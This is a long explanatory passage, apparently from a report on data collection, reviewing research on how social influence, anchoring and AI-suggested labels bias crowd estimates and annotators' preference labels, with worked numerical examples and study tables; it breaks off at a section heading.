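Lorenz and colleagues concluded that social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowds, while Becker and colleagues concluded that it can improve it. Their results differ less than their conclusions do. In both experiments, the spread of estimates fell sharply and individuals became more accurate. The main difference is in the group's error, which fell by 10% in one experiment and did not change significantly in the other.

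The group error in the Zurich experiment fell slightly, especially when students saw the mean, but the change wasn't significant. Becker ran simulations based on the Zurich data and concluded that the experiment was too small to detect an improvement reliably, so the lack of a significant change doesn't show that there was none.

The experiments also summarised the group's estimates differently, which matters when a few people guess very high. Suppose five people estimate 50, 60, 70, 80 and 290. Their mean is 110 and their median is 70. If each moves 40% of the way towards the mean, the mean stays the same but the median rises to 86. If the true value is 100, the median's error falls from 30 to 14, even though nobody knew more than anyone else. If the true value is 70, the median's error rises from 0 to 16.

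Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, combined theory and simulation with a reanalysis of four datasets covering 2,885 people. They found that the effect of social influence depends jointly on how the initial estimates are distributed and how much the network concentrates influence in a few people. An earlier modelling paper, *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), argued that it makes no sense to ask whether social influence is good or bad in general, because the answer depends on how diverse and accurate the group is to begin with.

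*The power of social influence on estimation accuracy (2014)* cites research on the Delphi method to question the Zurich result. In this method, people give anonymous estimates over several rounds and see a summary of the others' answers in between. Rowe, Wright and McColl found in 2005 that both statistical feedback and arguments improved accuracy. That would fit the model if the panellists who knew less revised their estimates more.

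### Showing something other than the group's average

The developer can also show people a value s instead of the group mean. In the worked example, the group's new mean is then 0.6 × 120 + 0.4 × s. Showing the true value of 100 brings the mean down to 112, which leaves a bias of 12. Showing 110 brings it down to 116, so even a biased source reduces the group's bias if it is less biased than the group.

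Because people move only part of the way toward the value they are shown, the value that removes the bias completely is 70, well below the truth. Any value between 20 and 120 leaves the group's mean closer to the truth than it was. The displayed value can therefore be almost 80 too low and still help, but it does harm if it is more than 20 too high.

In the Zurich experiment, this happened by accident. Students saw the ordinary mean of their group's estimates, which a few huge guesses had inflated. For the question about murders, the correct answer was 198. All the first guesses together had an ordinary mean of 838 and a geometric mean of 174, so the typical student guessed too low and then saw a number that was far too high. Lorenz and colleagues think this explains why the group error fell slightly when students saw the mean.

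Jayles, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *How social information can improve estimation accuracy in human groups*, tested displays of this kind in France and Japan. People took turns estimating quantities they knew little about, then saw the geometric mean of the last one or three answers and could revise their own. In some sequences, the researchers secretly inserted artificial participants who always gave the true value. When every answer came from a real person, the group's median did not improve significantly. As the researchers increased the share of true answers to 20%, 43% and 80%, the median moved closer to the truth.

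In a follow-up, *The impact of incorrect social information on collective wisdom in human groups*, Jayles, Escobedo and colleagues (2020) had 180 people estimate 32 quantities while artificial participants gave answers that were too high or too low by a set amount. To compare questions, the researchers divided the logarithm of each error by the typical spread for that question. On this scale, the group's bias was about −0.72, meaning people tended to underestimate.

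Misinformation improved the group's accuracy at almost every level tested. It helped most when it overstated the truth by more than the group had underestimated it, as the model predicts for people who move only part of the way toward the answers they see. In a simulation fitted to the data, answers that were too low made the group less accurate once they were about 1.2 units below the truth, while answers that were too high did so only beyond 7.2 units, even when they made up 43% of the sequence. The experiment tested overestimates only up to 3 units, so the 7.2-unit limit is an extrapolation.

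The false answers helped mainly because they pointed away from the group's bias, so this result doesn't show that people are good at spotting false information. *Social information use in adolescents* shows how easily an experiment can make social information look useful. The teenagers' first estimates were about 10% too low on average, and their second estimates were better, but the researchers had designed the information so that it usually pointed towards the correct value.

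Inserting correct answers is useful in annotation only for training or testing people, because a developer who already knows the right label doesn't need to collect it. Showing annotators the choices of a less biased group is more practical. If experts are less impressed by length than crowd workers, seeing the experts' choices could reduce the crowd workers' bias toward longer responses, even if nobody knows the correct label for each pair.

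### Correcting for a bias whose size is known

A developer who knows the usual size of a bias can correct for it without knowing the answer to each question. In the worked example, the developer subtracts 20 from the group mean and shows people 100 instead of 120.

*Crowd control* uses a related method. Sharing randomly chosen estimates does not reduce people's tendency to underestimate, so the researchers chose which estimates to show each person based on what they knew about this tendency. They aimed to counter one bias with another.

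The developer can also leave the display unchanged and correct the final average. Kao, Berdahl and colleagues did this for guesses about the number of objects in a jar in *Counteracting estimation bias and social influence to improve the wisdom of crowds* (2018). Individual guesses varied a lot, but their errors followed a predictable pattern. According to a summary in The Living Library, people usually guessed too low, and their guesses were more spread out for fuller jars. Kao and colleagues found that a mean corrected for these errors was highly accurate whether or not people had seen social information.

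In the averaging model, such a correction can still work after people see the group mean, because the mean is 120 both before and after. Subtracting 20 gives the right answer of 100 either way. However, a developer shouldn't correct both the mean people see and the final result. If people see 100, their revised mean is 112, and subtracting 20 from that gives 92.

Both methods need a good estimate of the bias. When people guess the number of sweets in a jar, someone can estimate the bias by filling jars with a known number and measuring how far the guesses fall short. For preference labels, the nearest equivalent is a set of test pairs, balanced for length, where the better response is known. A correction based on those pairs could still fail on other kinds of prompt, where length may be more useful to the reader.

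### How much weight people give to advice

The size of any correction depends on w. Psychologists usually find that people move less than halfway towards someone else's estimate. In 2004, Ilan Yaniv reported that people gave more weight to their own opinion than to an adviser's, and that more knowledgeable people discounted advice more. Using the advice still made their estimates more accurate. People may discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's.

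In the 2017 experiment with true answers, Jayles and colleagues found that people gave social information a median weight of 0.34, but individuals varied widely. Some ignored the information, some compromised and some adopted it completely. Fewer moved away from the value they had seen or went past it. People who ignored the information were the most accurate beforehand, a pattern that can improve the group mean. But they gained nothing when the information was good.

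Discounting an ordinary colleague's opinion reduces accuracy only slightly. Suppose two people are equally accurate, share no bias and make independent errors. If one of them gives the other's estimate a weight of 0.34, her own typical error falls by 26%, compared with 29% if she weighs the two estimates equally. Discounting information matters more when it is meant to correct a shared bias. If everyone gives the true value a weight of 0.34 and their own estimate a weight of 0.66, 66% of the bias remains.

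Yaniv found that people gave less weight to advice that was further from their own opinion. Jayles and colleagues found the opposite in 2017, and suggest that this is because their participants knew very little about the quantities they were estimating. It is therefore unclear how an annotator would react to a colleague who strongly disagrees with her. If she knows the subject well, Yaniv's result suggests that she will discount the colleague's view, even if the colleague has noticed a bias that she shares with everyone else.

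*Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* reports that people in groups of 12 followed an average substantially more than they followed a list of separate estimates. An average hides disagreement that might have made people cautious.

People may also give more weight to estimates on one side of their own. In the jar experiment, the researchers invented other people's guesses. Guesses above a participant's own had more influence than those below it, even when the lower ones were more accurate. If a group underestimates, this tendency raises its mean towards the truth. In the worked example, the group overestimates, so the same tendency moves the mean further from the truth. If people at 90 move halfway to the mean and people at 150 move only 30% of the way, the mean rises from 120 to 123.

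### From numbers to a choice between two texts

An annotator can only keep her label or switch it; she can't move 40% of the way from answer A to answer B. As a result, following a panel's verdict can increase a bias she shares with the panel. In the earlier example of annotators who favour length, each chose the worse answer 62% of the time and a panel of 25 chose it 90% of the time. Suppose a new annotator with the same bias sees the panel's verdict and adopts it with probability 0.4, otherwise keeping her own choice. She labels the worse answer as better with probability 0.6 × 0.62 + 0.4 × 0.90, or about 73%.

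In the averaging model, sharing estimates did not change the bias. Here it makes the labels more biased, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to them would double the worse answer's lead, from 0.5 to 1.0. If the annotators had no bias and chose the worse answer only 38% of the time, the panel would pick it 10% of the time and the new annotator's error rate would fall to 27%. Showing the majority verdict makes the more common choice even more common. If the new annotator copied one randomly chosen colleague instead, the error rate would stay at 62% with the bias and 38% without it.

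A rating scale would work more like a numerical estimate, because annotators could move partway toward other people's ratings. But developers usually discard how strong each preference is before training, so a shift from "A is much better" to "A is slightly better" would be lost.

The link between accuracy and stubbornness may not carry over to preference labels either. Someone who knows roughly how many people live in Tokyo has a good reason to ignore a crowd that doesn't. An annotator who insists that the longer answer is better may know the subject, or she may just have a strong preference for detail. If the most biased annotators are also the most certain, social information will spread their bias.

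The incentives also differ. The Zurich students earned more for accurate estimates and nothing for agreeing with each other. Workers whose annotation company scores them on how often they match their colleagues would have a reason to copy a visible answer even when they think it is wrong. Lorenz and colleagues also suspect that people follow each other more on matters of opinion, where there is no correct answer, but they didn't test this.

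On such matters, a smaller spread may not be an improvement, because some of the differences between labels reflect what people want. If 60% prefer a gentle reply to a blunt one and seeing other people's judgments raises this to 80%, the labels overstate how many users would like the gentle reply.

Finally, judging a text often includes searching for problems, which averaging does not capture. Becker points out that two wrong estimates can average to the right number, but two failed solutions to a problem can't be averaged into a correct one. Adding people makes it more likely that at least one will solve the problem. If one annotator in ten notices that a program deletes the user's files, the vote may still be nine to one in the program's favour. Showing the others only that vote would probably make them more confident in the program.

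## Anchoring on a label or rating seen first

A nine-to-one vote is at least some evidence about a program, but people also shift their judgments towards uninformative numbers. Psychologists call this effect anchoring, and they call the value seen before judging the anchor. If anchoring affects preference labels, then showing an annotator any label or rating before she judges will change what she records.

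In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) had people watch a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65. People then said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65. The medians differed by 20 points, which is 36% of the 55-point difference between the two irrelevant numbers.

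*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, found that high and low anchors moved judgments apart by an average of 0.83 standard deviations. The effect stayed large after corrections for publication bias. At that average, if estimates follow a bell curve, someone who saw the high anchor will give a higher answer than someone who saw the low one about 72% of the time. But about 94% of the variation between results reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average doesn't reliably predict the size of the effect in a particular task.

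Anchoring was weaker or absent when the anchor was a random number, when it measured something other than the quantity being estimated, or when people saw it without comparing it with the answer. A suggested label fits none of these exceptions, because it is about the item being labeled and the annotator has to accept or reject it.

### Why anchors pull

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment. People start from the anchor, move towards a sensible answer and stop too early, perhaps at the first value that seems plausible. Someone who considers anything from 20% to 45% plausible would then stop near 45% when starting from 65%, and near 20% when starting from 10%. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* challenges this explanation, reporting no evidence that people adjust from anchors in a single direction.

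Another explanation is selective recall. When people ask themselves whether the answer could be 65%, they think of facts that would make 65% reasonable, and those facts are still on their minds when they give an estimate. Similarly, an annotator who sees answer A marked as better may look for strengths in A and faults in B.

People may also take the anchor as a hint, assuming that nobody would show them a number without a reason. This can be sensible when the anchor contains real information, as a house's listing price does about its value. *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996) describes a study in which estate agents valued a house more highly when its listing price was higher. Hint-taking can't explain the effect of the wheel of fortune, which everyone could see was irrelevant, but it may explain why random numbers usually have less effect than other anchors.

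When the label is a choice between two answers, insufficient adjustment explains little of the anchoring, because there is no scale to adjust along. The other two explanations still apply, and they call for different remedies. An annotator who recalls evidence selectively needs a reason to look for evidence on the other side, while one who treats the label she saw first as a hint needs to know how reliable its source is.

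### Warnings, rewards and counter-arguments

Wilson and colleagues tested whether telling people about anchoring and asking them to resist it reduces the effect. Their participants were 408 psychology students who said they knew little about how many doctors practised in their town. The students estimated how many doctors the local phone book listed. Those in the anchored groups first copied down an ID number and said whether the number of doctors was higher or lower than that number.

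Students who saw no anchor guessed 219 on average. One anchored group, which gave its estimate before hearing any warning, averaged 745. Three other anchored groups were warned before making the comparison that a large number would push their answers up. They averaged between 487 and 539, so more than half of the anchor's effect remained. The warnings may have helped even less than these averages suggest, because Wilson and colleagues found no significant difference between any two of the anchored groups.

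The warnings had some effect. Students who were wrongly told that a large number would push their answers down gave higher estimates (641) than those who heard the correct warning. People seem to correct in whatever direction they are told, but nobody can tell them how far, because they don't know what they would have answered without the anchor. They also underestimate the anchor's effect. Students who said the number hadn't affected them at all still guessed 365 on average.

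Rewarding accuracy hasn't reliably reduced anchoring either. In another of the experiments, 58 students competed for a dinner for two by trying to give the most accurate answer to one question. The anchor raised their estimates of the number of doctors whether the prize depended on that question or on a different one. Competing on the doctors question made students think they were less influenced than other people, but there was no sign that they were. But with so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate reduction. Tversky and Kahneman also found that paying for accuracy made no difference.

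The wider evidence on incentives is inconsistent. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* found smaller anchoring effects in studies that offered incentives. An earlier version of the same work, *50 Years of Anchoring*, also reports a pre-registered experiment with 1,968 people, in which debiasing interventions reduced anchoring but incentives did not.

Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson proposed an explanation for such conflicts in 2010. They found that incentives made people move further from an anchor if they were confident about which direction to move in. People who aren't sure whether the anchor is too high or too low can try harder without getting closer to the truth. An annotator who sees that someone rated an answer 4 out of 5 usually doesn't know whether that rating is too high or too low, so a bonus for accuracy may do little to improve her own rating.

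Asking people to argue against the anchor looks more promising. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer reported in 2000 that car experts who had heard a price for a used car were less influenced by it if they first gave reasons why it might be wrong. This fits the selective recall explanation, since giving reasons brings to mind evidence people would otherwise neglect. An annotation team could ask annotators for the best reason to reject the suggested answer before they choose. That would take time on every pair and might push them too far against the suggested answer, because most answers have some fault that a determined reader can find.

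### Ratings and votes on display

Doctors in a phone book have a true number. Films and jokes don't, and people rating them have even less to hold on to.

In 2003, Cosley and co-authors asked users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, to re-rate films. The site sometimes showed a predicted rating that the researchers had raised or lowered, and users' new ratings moved towards it. The reference standard was each user's own earlier opinion. Opinions drift a little over time, but drift alone wouldn't move ratings towards the altered predictions.

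Adomavicius and co-authors extended this in 2013 with three laboratory experiments on television programmes and jokes. People gave higher ratings after seeing a high prediction than after seeing a low one, even though they had just watched the programme. Ratings moved roughly in proportion to how far the researchers shifted the prediction. The effect also depended on how reliable people thought the system was, which suggests that they were partly treating its predictions as useful information.

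The same group later tried to remove the effect, both by changing how the prediction appeared and by correcting ratings afterwards, and found it hard to eliminate. Correcting ratings afterwards is difficult partly because a prediction may not influence everyone equally. Suppose a person who would have given a film 3 stars sees a prediction of 5, moves 30% of the way towards it and records 3.6. A developer who knows all this can recover the original rating, since (3.6 − 0.3 × 5)/0.7 = 3. But if another person ignores the prediction and gives the film 3.6 because that is her own opinion, the same correction wrongly changes her rating to 3. With a preference label, the developer sees only which answer the annotator chose, and so has even less information for making a correction.

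The recommendation system then bases its next predictions on these contaminated ratings. A developer who showed annotators the reward model's scores while collecting labels to train the next reward model would create the same feedback loop.

The largest experiment on displayed opinions took place on a social news site where users vote comments up or down and can see the running score. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) randomly gave some of 101,281 new comments one fake up-vote or down-vote. A fake up-vote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote the comment up and raised its final score by 25% on average. Fake down-votes had no lasting effect, because other users tended to correct them by voting the comments up.

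People apparently object to undeserved criticism more than to undeserved praise, so mistaken up-votes and down-votes don't cancel out. If chance determines which comments get an early up-vote, the damage is mostly noise, since a lucky comment is no more likely to be long than short. But if the first voters like long comments, their votes will attract more votes to long comments, including from people who don't share that taste.

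People voted on one comment at a time. When annotators compare two answers, an earlier judgment in favor of A also counts against B, so it isn't clear whether they would follow that judgment, as the voters did with praise, or correct it.

### Labels suggested by a model

Annotation projects increasingly have a language model propose a label and a person check it. The person may then consider other labels only if they find the proposed one unacceptable, which is a different task from choosing a label from scratch.

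In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how much seeing suggested labels first changes the labels people choose. They recruited 410 online workers to identify themes in excerpts from community conversations, mainly about health and vaccination in New York during the Covid-19 pandemic. Each of 200 New York excerpts went to five people, who could apply any of 20 labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism". A control group worked unaided. Three other groups saw labels from GPT-4, one as plain text, one as text marked as coming from AI, and one already highlighted on the form.

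The table shows what share of GPT-4's labels the annotators also applied. The ranges cover the different ways of showing the suggestions.

| Annotators who had to apply the label | No suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The majority vote left out 60% of GPT-4's labels when people worked without suggestions, but only 13–19% when they saw suggestions. It therefore included roughly seven in ten of the labels it would otherwise have omitted. Pooling five people's votes did not prevent this, because all five had seen the same suggestion. Unanimous agreement was most common when the labels were already highlighted.

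The same suggestions also raised the model's score against the human labels. Schroeder and colleagues measured this with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses labels or adds wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, although its output was identical. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.44 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its own suggestions.

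Seeing GPT-4's suggestions could also change what a researcher concludes about New Yorkers from these labels. Annotators who saw the suggestions as text found 19 excerpts in which someone based a vaccination decision on data, compared with 4 for unaided annotators.

Common quality checks would have missed this. People who saw suggestions felt more confident, agreed with each other more, and failed test questions about as often as the control group. They didn't work faster, although they spent part of their time on an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

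This doesn't show that the labels got worse, because Schroeder and colleagues had no expert verdicts to compare them with, and agreement among unaided annotators was only low to medium. Someone choosing from 20 labels can easily overlook one, and a suggestion may remind her of it. Suggestions would mostly lack this benefit for preference labels, where both options are already on the screen, so the experiment may overstate how much they would change a choice between two answers.

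An objective task makes it easier to see when people reject bad suggestions. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The workers believed the figures came from an AI system, but the researchers had prepared them by hand. Four of the seven tables that counted towards the results came with a wrong figure, which the researchers could identify from expert labels.

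Workers judged 66–68% of the suggestions correctly. Accepting every suggestion would have been correct only 43% of the time, so they did more than approve what they saw. They caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke a rule about what counts as a valid figure.

The study had no group without suggestions, so it can't show how many of the remaining errors came from anchoring. Some probably came from confusion. On one difficult table the suggested figure was correct, so anchoring would have led workers to accept it, but only 21% handled the table correctly.

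A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% of workers had no meaningful effect, and neither did showing three correct or three incorrect suggestions at the start. Workers who disliked AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. When workers had to type in the right figure to reject a suggested one, they rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right, and accuracy barely changed. Requiring a written explanation only from annotators who disagree with a suggested label would give them a similar reason to agree.

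### Why some annotation studies found little bias

Research on suggested labels predates chatbots, and its conclusions differ. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, found clear anchoring among five students who had trained for months to mark the grammar of sentences. For each of 360 sentences, one student annotated from scratch and another checked the result. Two more students corrected the output of two different parsers, programs that analyse grammar automatically.

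Both parsers identified about 82% of grammatical links correctly when measured against the labels that began with a person. Each scored 88–89% against labels made by correcting its own output, and 84–85% against labels made by correcting the other parser's output. Where labels disagreed, the fifth student, who didn't know where each came from, preferred the ones that began with a person 57–64% of the time. Starting from a parser's output therefore lowered the quality of the labels, at least as judged by someone with the same training.

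Most of the harm came from mistakes that only one parser made. The judge preferred the human alternative to a label the student had approved 74–85% of the time when only one parser had proposed that label, but only 52–58% of the time when both had. A suggestion may therefore be safer to show when two tools agree on it, unless they share a bias, as two language models trained on similar preference labels might.

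In *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains*, Schulz, Meyer and colleagues (2019) reached a more reassuring conclusion. Nine experts in medicine or teaching marked the steps of reasoning in students' written diagnoses, and five of them received suggestions from a moderately accurate model. Those five accepted only a little over half of the suggestions. Their agreement with the model was about 0.1 higher than that of the unaided experts, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

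Schulz and colleagues call this bias negligible because experts who saw suggestions agreed with unaided experts about as well as unaided experts agreed with each other. That comparison is weak because each field had only two unaided experts. In medicine, part of the shift towards the model also remained after the suggestions stopped.

Expertise may explain some of the difference from the online workers. In one of the experiments by Wilson and colleagues, people who knew more about the United Nations were not influenced by an arbitrary number. But the grammar students were also well trained, and they anchored. The quality of the suggestions probably matters too, since people have more reason to keep checking when they often find mistakes.

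Good suggestions can also raise accuracy. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021), 21 students labelled tweets about the government's pandemic measures as supportive, critical, neutral or unrelated. On 60 test tweets with expert labels, students who saw suggestions from a fixed model were right 91% of the time, compared with 71% for students who saw no suggestions.

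However, that model had learned from expert labels that included the test tweets, and its suggestions for them matched the experts 97% of the time. On tweets held out of its training, it was right only about 68% of the time, slightly less often than the unaided students on the test tweets. The improvement therefore shows the effect of nearly perfect suggestions, and the same model might have helped very little on new tweets. The students rejected more than a quarter of its suggestions overall, so they were still using their own judgment.

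### Using an anchor to correct a bias

If people follow suggestions this readily, a developer might use suggestions to counteract a bias, such as the preference for longer answers among the annotators in the earlier example. Those annotators choose the longer answer 62% of the time when it is worse, and wrongly reject it 18% of the time when it is better by the same amount. If both kinds of pair are equally common, 40% of their labels are wrong.

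Suppose that, as in the earlier case of a panel's verdict, each annotator adopts a suggested label 40% of the time and otherwise makes her own choice. Her error rate then falls only if the suggestions are wrong less often than she is. The table compares a source of suggestions that is right 80% of the time on both kinds of pair with one that always suggests the longer answer, as a model trained on these annotators' labels might.

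| Suggestion | Errors when the longer answer is worse | Errors when it is better | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 18% | 40% |
| Right 80% of the time | 45% | 19% | 32% |
| Always the longer answer | 77% | 11% | 44% |

The accurate suggestions reduce errors where length misleads people, but do slight harm where length points to the right answer. The suggestions based on length make the bias worse. A developer couldn't distinguish the two kinds of suggestions by the annotators' behaviour alone, because people follow both equally often.

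On a rating scale, an anchor has slightly more room for error. In the averaging model, it can help even if it is further from the truth than people's own estimates, provided it lies on the opposite side of the truth, but the developer has to know which side that is. For both labels and ratings, using an anchor as a correction requires a reference standard for at least a sample of the items. The sample should include enough pairs in which the usual bias leads to the wrong answer, because a suggestion model could do well on average and still fail on those pairs.

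A developer who has checked the suggestions this carefully may not need to show them to annotators. In the example, using the accurate suggestions directly as labels would give 20% errors, compared with 32% when annotators see them before labeling. Suggestions that are right 80% of the time include four right ones for every wrong one, so human review reduces errors only if annotators reject wrong suggestions at more than four times the rate at which they reject right ones.

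## Experiments in which annotators see or discuss each other's answers

An annotator may accept a wrong label suggested by a colleague, just as they may accept one suggested by a model. But colleagues can also explain their answers and respond to objections. Researchers have shown crowd workers other people's answers, with or without reasons, and have had them discuss answers live with a partner. In the experiments below, annotators did tasks such as describing photographs, judging search results and telling dog breeds apart. None of the experiments collected preference labels for language model outputs.

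### Popular tags and stereotypes

In *Social Cues, Social Biases*, Otterbacher (2018) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to describe photographs of smiling bartenders, firefighters and police officers in their own words. Each occupation had four photographs, showing a black woman, a black man, a white woman and a white man. Some workers saw only the photograph, while others also saw three "popular tags", always "smile", "strong" and "clever".

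The experiment looked for a bias in word choice. People tend to describe someone who fits their expectations in abstract terms, such as "friendly", and someone who doesn't in concrete terms, such as "holding a hose". Abstract words suggest lasting traits. If workers mention white men's characters but other people's clothes, a system trained on their descriptions may learn to do the same.

Software calculated the percentage of strongly subjective words in each description. Three independent coders recorded whether each one mentioned the person's character or mood, and whether it contained a judgment of them. The coders agreed closely, with scores of 0.89 and 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The analysis covered 1,260 descriptions written by white native English speakers.

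| Difference in the descriptions | Without tags | With tags |
|---|---|---|
| More subjective words for white people | Bartenders | Bartenders |
| More subjective words for men | None | Bartenders and firefighters |
| Character or mood mentioned more often for white people | None | Bartenders and firefighters |
| Character or mood mentioned more often for men | None | Bartenders and firefighters |

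White men also used more subjective words for other white men than for everyone else, but only when they saw the tags. White women showed no such preference for their own group, with or without the tags.

The tags seem to have brought out stereotypes, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Otterbacher analysed the two conditions separately and didn't test whether they differed. An effect can be significant in one condition and not in the other even when its size barely changes. The one racial difference that appeared in both conditions explained 6% of the variation each time, so the tags didn't strengthen it. Without tags, workers also passed judgment more often on the white female bartender and less often on the black one, and this difference disappeared with tags.

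The results also fit the theory less well than Otterbacher suggests. The theory predicted a gap between men and women for firefighters and police officers, who are mostly men, but not for bartenders, 56% of whom are women. The gap appeared for bartenders but not for police officers.

Otterbacher chose the tags rather than taking them from workers, and "strong" may suit a stereotype of men better than another tag would have. The tags were also a hint about the kind of description the requester wanted, so an example in the instructions might have had the same effect. The study suggests that displayed answers can bring out a bias, but it can't show what effect real answers from other workers would have.

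### A running count of votes

In *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, Eickhoff (2018) tested the effect of showing workers vote counts on a task with a clearer reference standard. Workers judged whether a document was relevant to a search topic, and Eickhoff compared their labels with those of experts at NIST, the US standards institute. Workers who saw no votes agreed with the experts about 80% of the time.

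In the first experiment, workers saw a made-up count of how many of the last 10 users had called a document relevant. The higher the count, the more often workers called the document relevant, whether or not it was. Low counts made them call it relevant less often, though this effect was slightly weaker, and evenly split votes had little effect.

In the second experiment, workers saw the actual votes of earlier workers, and accuracy fell from 80% to 76%. This is surprising, because most of those votes were presumably right, and copying spreads correct labels as well as mistakes. Eickhoff attributes the drop to early wrong votes that later workers followed. Such copying can lower average accuracy if the mistakes are concentrated on certain documents.

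Suppose workers are right 95% of the time on easy documents, which make up three-quarters of the total, and 35% of the time on hard ones, which they tend to misunderstand in the same way. Their average accuracy is 80%. A large panel's majority will be right about the easy documents and wrong about the hard ones. If each new worker adopts the majority's label 40% of the time, accuracy rises to 97% on the easy documents but falls to 21% on the hard ones. The average drops to 78% because accuracy on the easy documents had little room to rise. Workers may also have read less carefully when they could see a vote count, which would lower accuracy even without any shared mistakes.

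A larger comparison covered 4,500 pairs of topics and documents. Overall accuracy was 69% when annotators could see each other's votes and 79% when they couldn't. The gap varied from 1 to 22 percentage points across nine test sets, so a developer couldn't use the same correction for all of them.

Eickhoff also used these labels to train two systems to rank search results, and scored their rankings from 0 to 1. Training on labels collected with visible votes lowered the score of one system by 0.01 to 0.04 and that of the other, a neural network, by 0.05 to 0.10. The neural network then scored lower on all three document collections than a standard search formula that needs no labels.

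Picking the best of several answers to a question is closer to giving a preference label. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2018), in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, found that people strongly favoured answers near the top of a list. This bias grew when an answer seemed popular, when it received more attention, and when the list was longer. Each of these effects was weak on its own, but together they made people's choices a poor indicator of the answers' quality. Showing people how popular an answer is can therefore strengthen their bias towards answers near the top.

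### An argument for the other answer

Unlike a vote count, an argument gives an annotator reasoning to check. In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) built a system that collects arguments from some workers and shows them to others who disagree. Workers decided whether a sentence established that a certain person had lived in a certain place. This is harder than it sounds because, under the guidelines, working somewhere doesn't count, but holding national office does.

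Each worker first gave an independent answer. Some were also asked to justify their answers by referring to the guidelines. A later worker who chose the opposite answer read one of these justifications and could then revise her choice.

Arguments from selected workers raised individual accuracy from 58% to 78%. At the same cost, the complete system reached 84%, compared with 64% for a statistical method that estimates each worker's reliability and 58% for a simple majority vote, which was no better than a single worker. If workers had made independent errors, a majority of five would have been right about 65% of the time, so they seem to have shared many mistakes that voting couldn't correct, and the arguments corrected some of these.

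This success depended on whose arguments people read and who was reading them. In an early version, bad arguments led almost as many workers to abandon a correct answer as good arguments led to correct a wrong one. Drapeau and colleagues then favoured workers whose explanations scored highly on a measure of reading difficulty. They describe argumentation without this selection as only moderately effective. Choosing workers by the length of their explanations also worked well. For preference labels, both methods could select the people most impressed by long or elaborate answers.

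The earlier example of annotators who favour length shows why the balance between good and bad arguments matters. Suppose each annotator reads one argument against her choice, and the longer answer is better in half of the pairs and worse in the rest. The table shows how often the final labels are wrong.

| Effect of the arguments | Errors when the longer answer is worse | Errors when it is better | All errors |
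|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments shown | 62% | 18% | 40% |
| Right and wrong arguments each persuade 30% of readers | 55% | 37% | 46% |
| Right arguments persuade 40%, wrong ones 10% | 41% | 19% | 30% |

If arguments for right and wrong answers are equally persuasive, they make the labels worse overall, because more annotators start out right than wrong. In this example, arguments for the right answer must be more than one and a half times as persuasive as arguments for the wrong one to reduce the total number of errors.

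If right arguments are four times as persuasive as wrong ones, most annotators choose the better answer in both kinds of pair, so a majority vote would be correct. A panel's verdict made the same annotators worse on the misleading pairs because it always supports the more common choice. This procedure instead gives every annotator an argument against her own choice, even when few people hold the opposing view.

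### Two minutes with a partner

In *Working in Pairs*, Ho and Yin (2018) let workers talk so that they could ask each other questions, which they can't do when they only read a written argument. Both members of a pair first answered alone. They then entered a chat room, saw each other's answers, discussed the task for up to two minutes and gave their final answers separately. A correct final answer earned a bonus of 10 cents.

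Each worker decided whether a dog was a Siberian husky or a malamute, copied a licence plate from a photograph, or transcribed a short recording. Between 250 and 388 people took part in each task. A random half did two tasks with a partner at the start, while the others began alone. In all three tasks, final answers after discussion were significantly better than answers from people working alone.

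The dog task gives the best evidence on systematic bias, because Ho and Yin also combined several people's labels for it. When people worked alone, the majority vote mislabelled roughly 20% of the dogs, and adding voters didn't help. Having people discuss the dogs before labelling them reduced this to 10%.

Workers might have tried harder because they knew a partner would see their answers. In the dog task, workers with a partner spent about 21 seconds before the chat, compared with 16 for those working alone. But their answers before the chat were significantly better in only one of the three tasks, transcription. Workers with a partner improved between their first and final answers in all three tasks, so most of the gain came from the conversation.

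The improvement didn't carry over to later tasks that people did alone. To find out why, Ho and Yin ran further experiments in which people chose which of two meals had more of a certain nutrient. Discussion improved later solo work only when an expert explained the right answer afterwards and the later tasks involved the same idea. In a follow-up with 494 workers, those who got only the expert's explanation made errors in 22.7% of later tasks, compared with 27.3% for those who also had a discussion. The difference was not significant, but it gives no sign that discussion added anything to the explanation.

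The chat logs suggest that this happened because partners solved one problem without learning a rule that applied to the next. For example, two partners might work out that peanut butter contains more protein than a banana, then have to choose between peanut butter and cream cheese. Annotators who discuss a few pairs of chatbot answers may likewise correct those labels but keep the habit that caused the errors.

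A later system, *Cicero*, let workers argue in real time over several turns. It raised average individual accuracy by 16.7 percentage points on the kind of task that MicroTalk used. The *Cicero* paper reports a gain of 6.8 points for earlier argumentation systems, far below the 20 points that Drapeau and colleagues report for arguments from selected workers. In a word game with many possible answers, *Cicero* raised accuracy from 66.7% to 98.8%.

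### Partners with different perspectives

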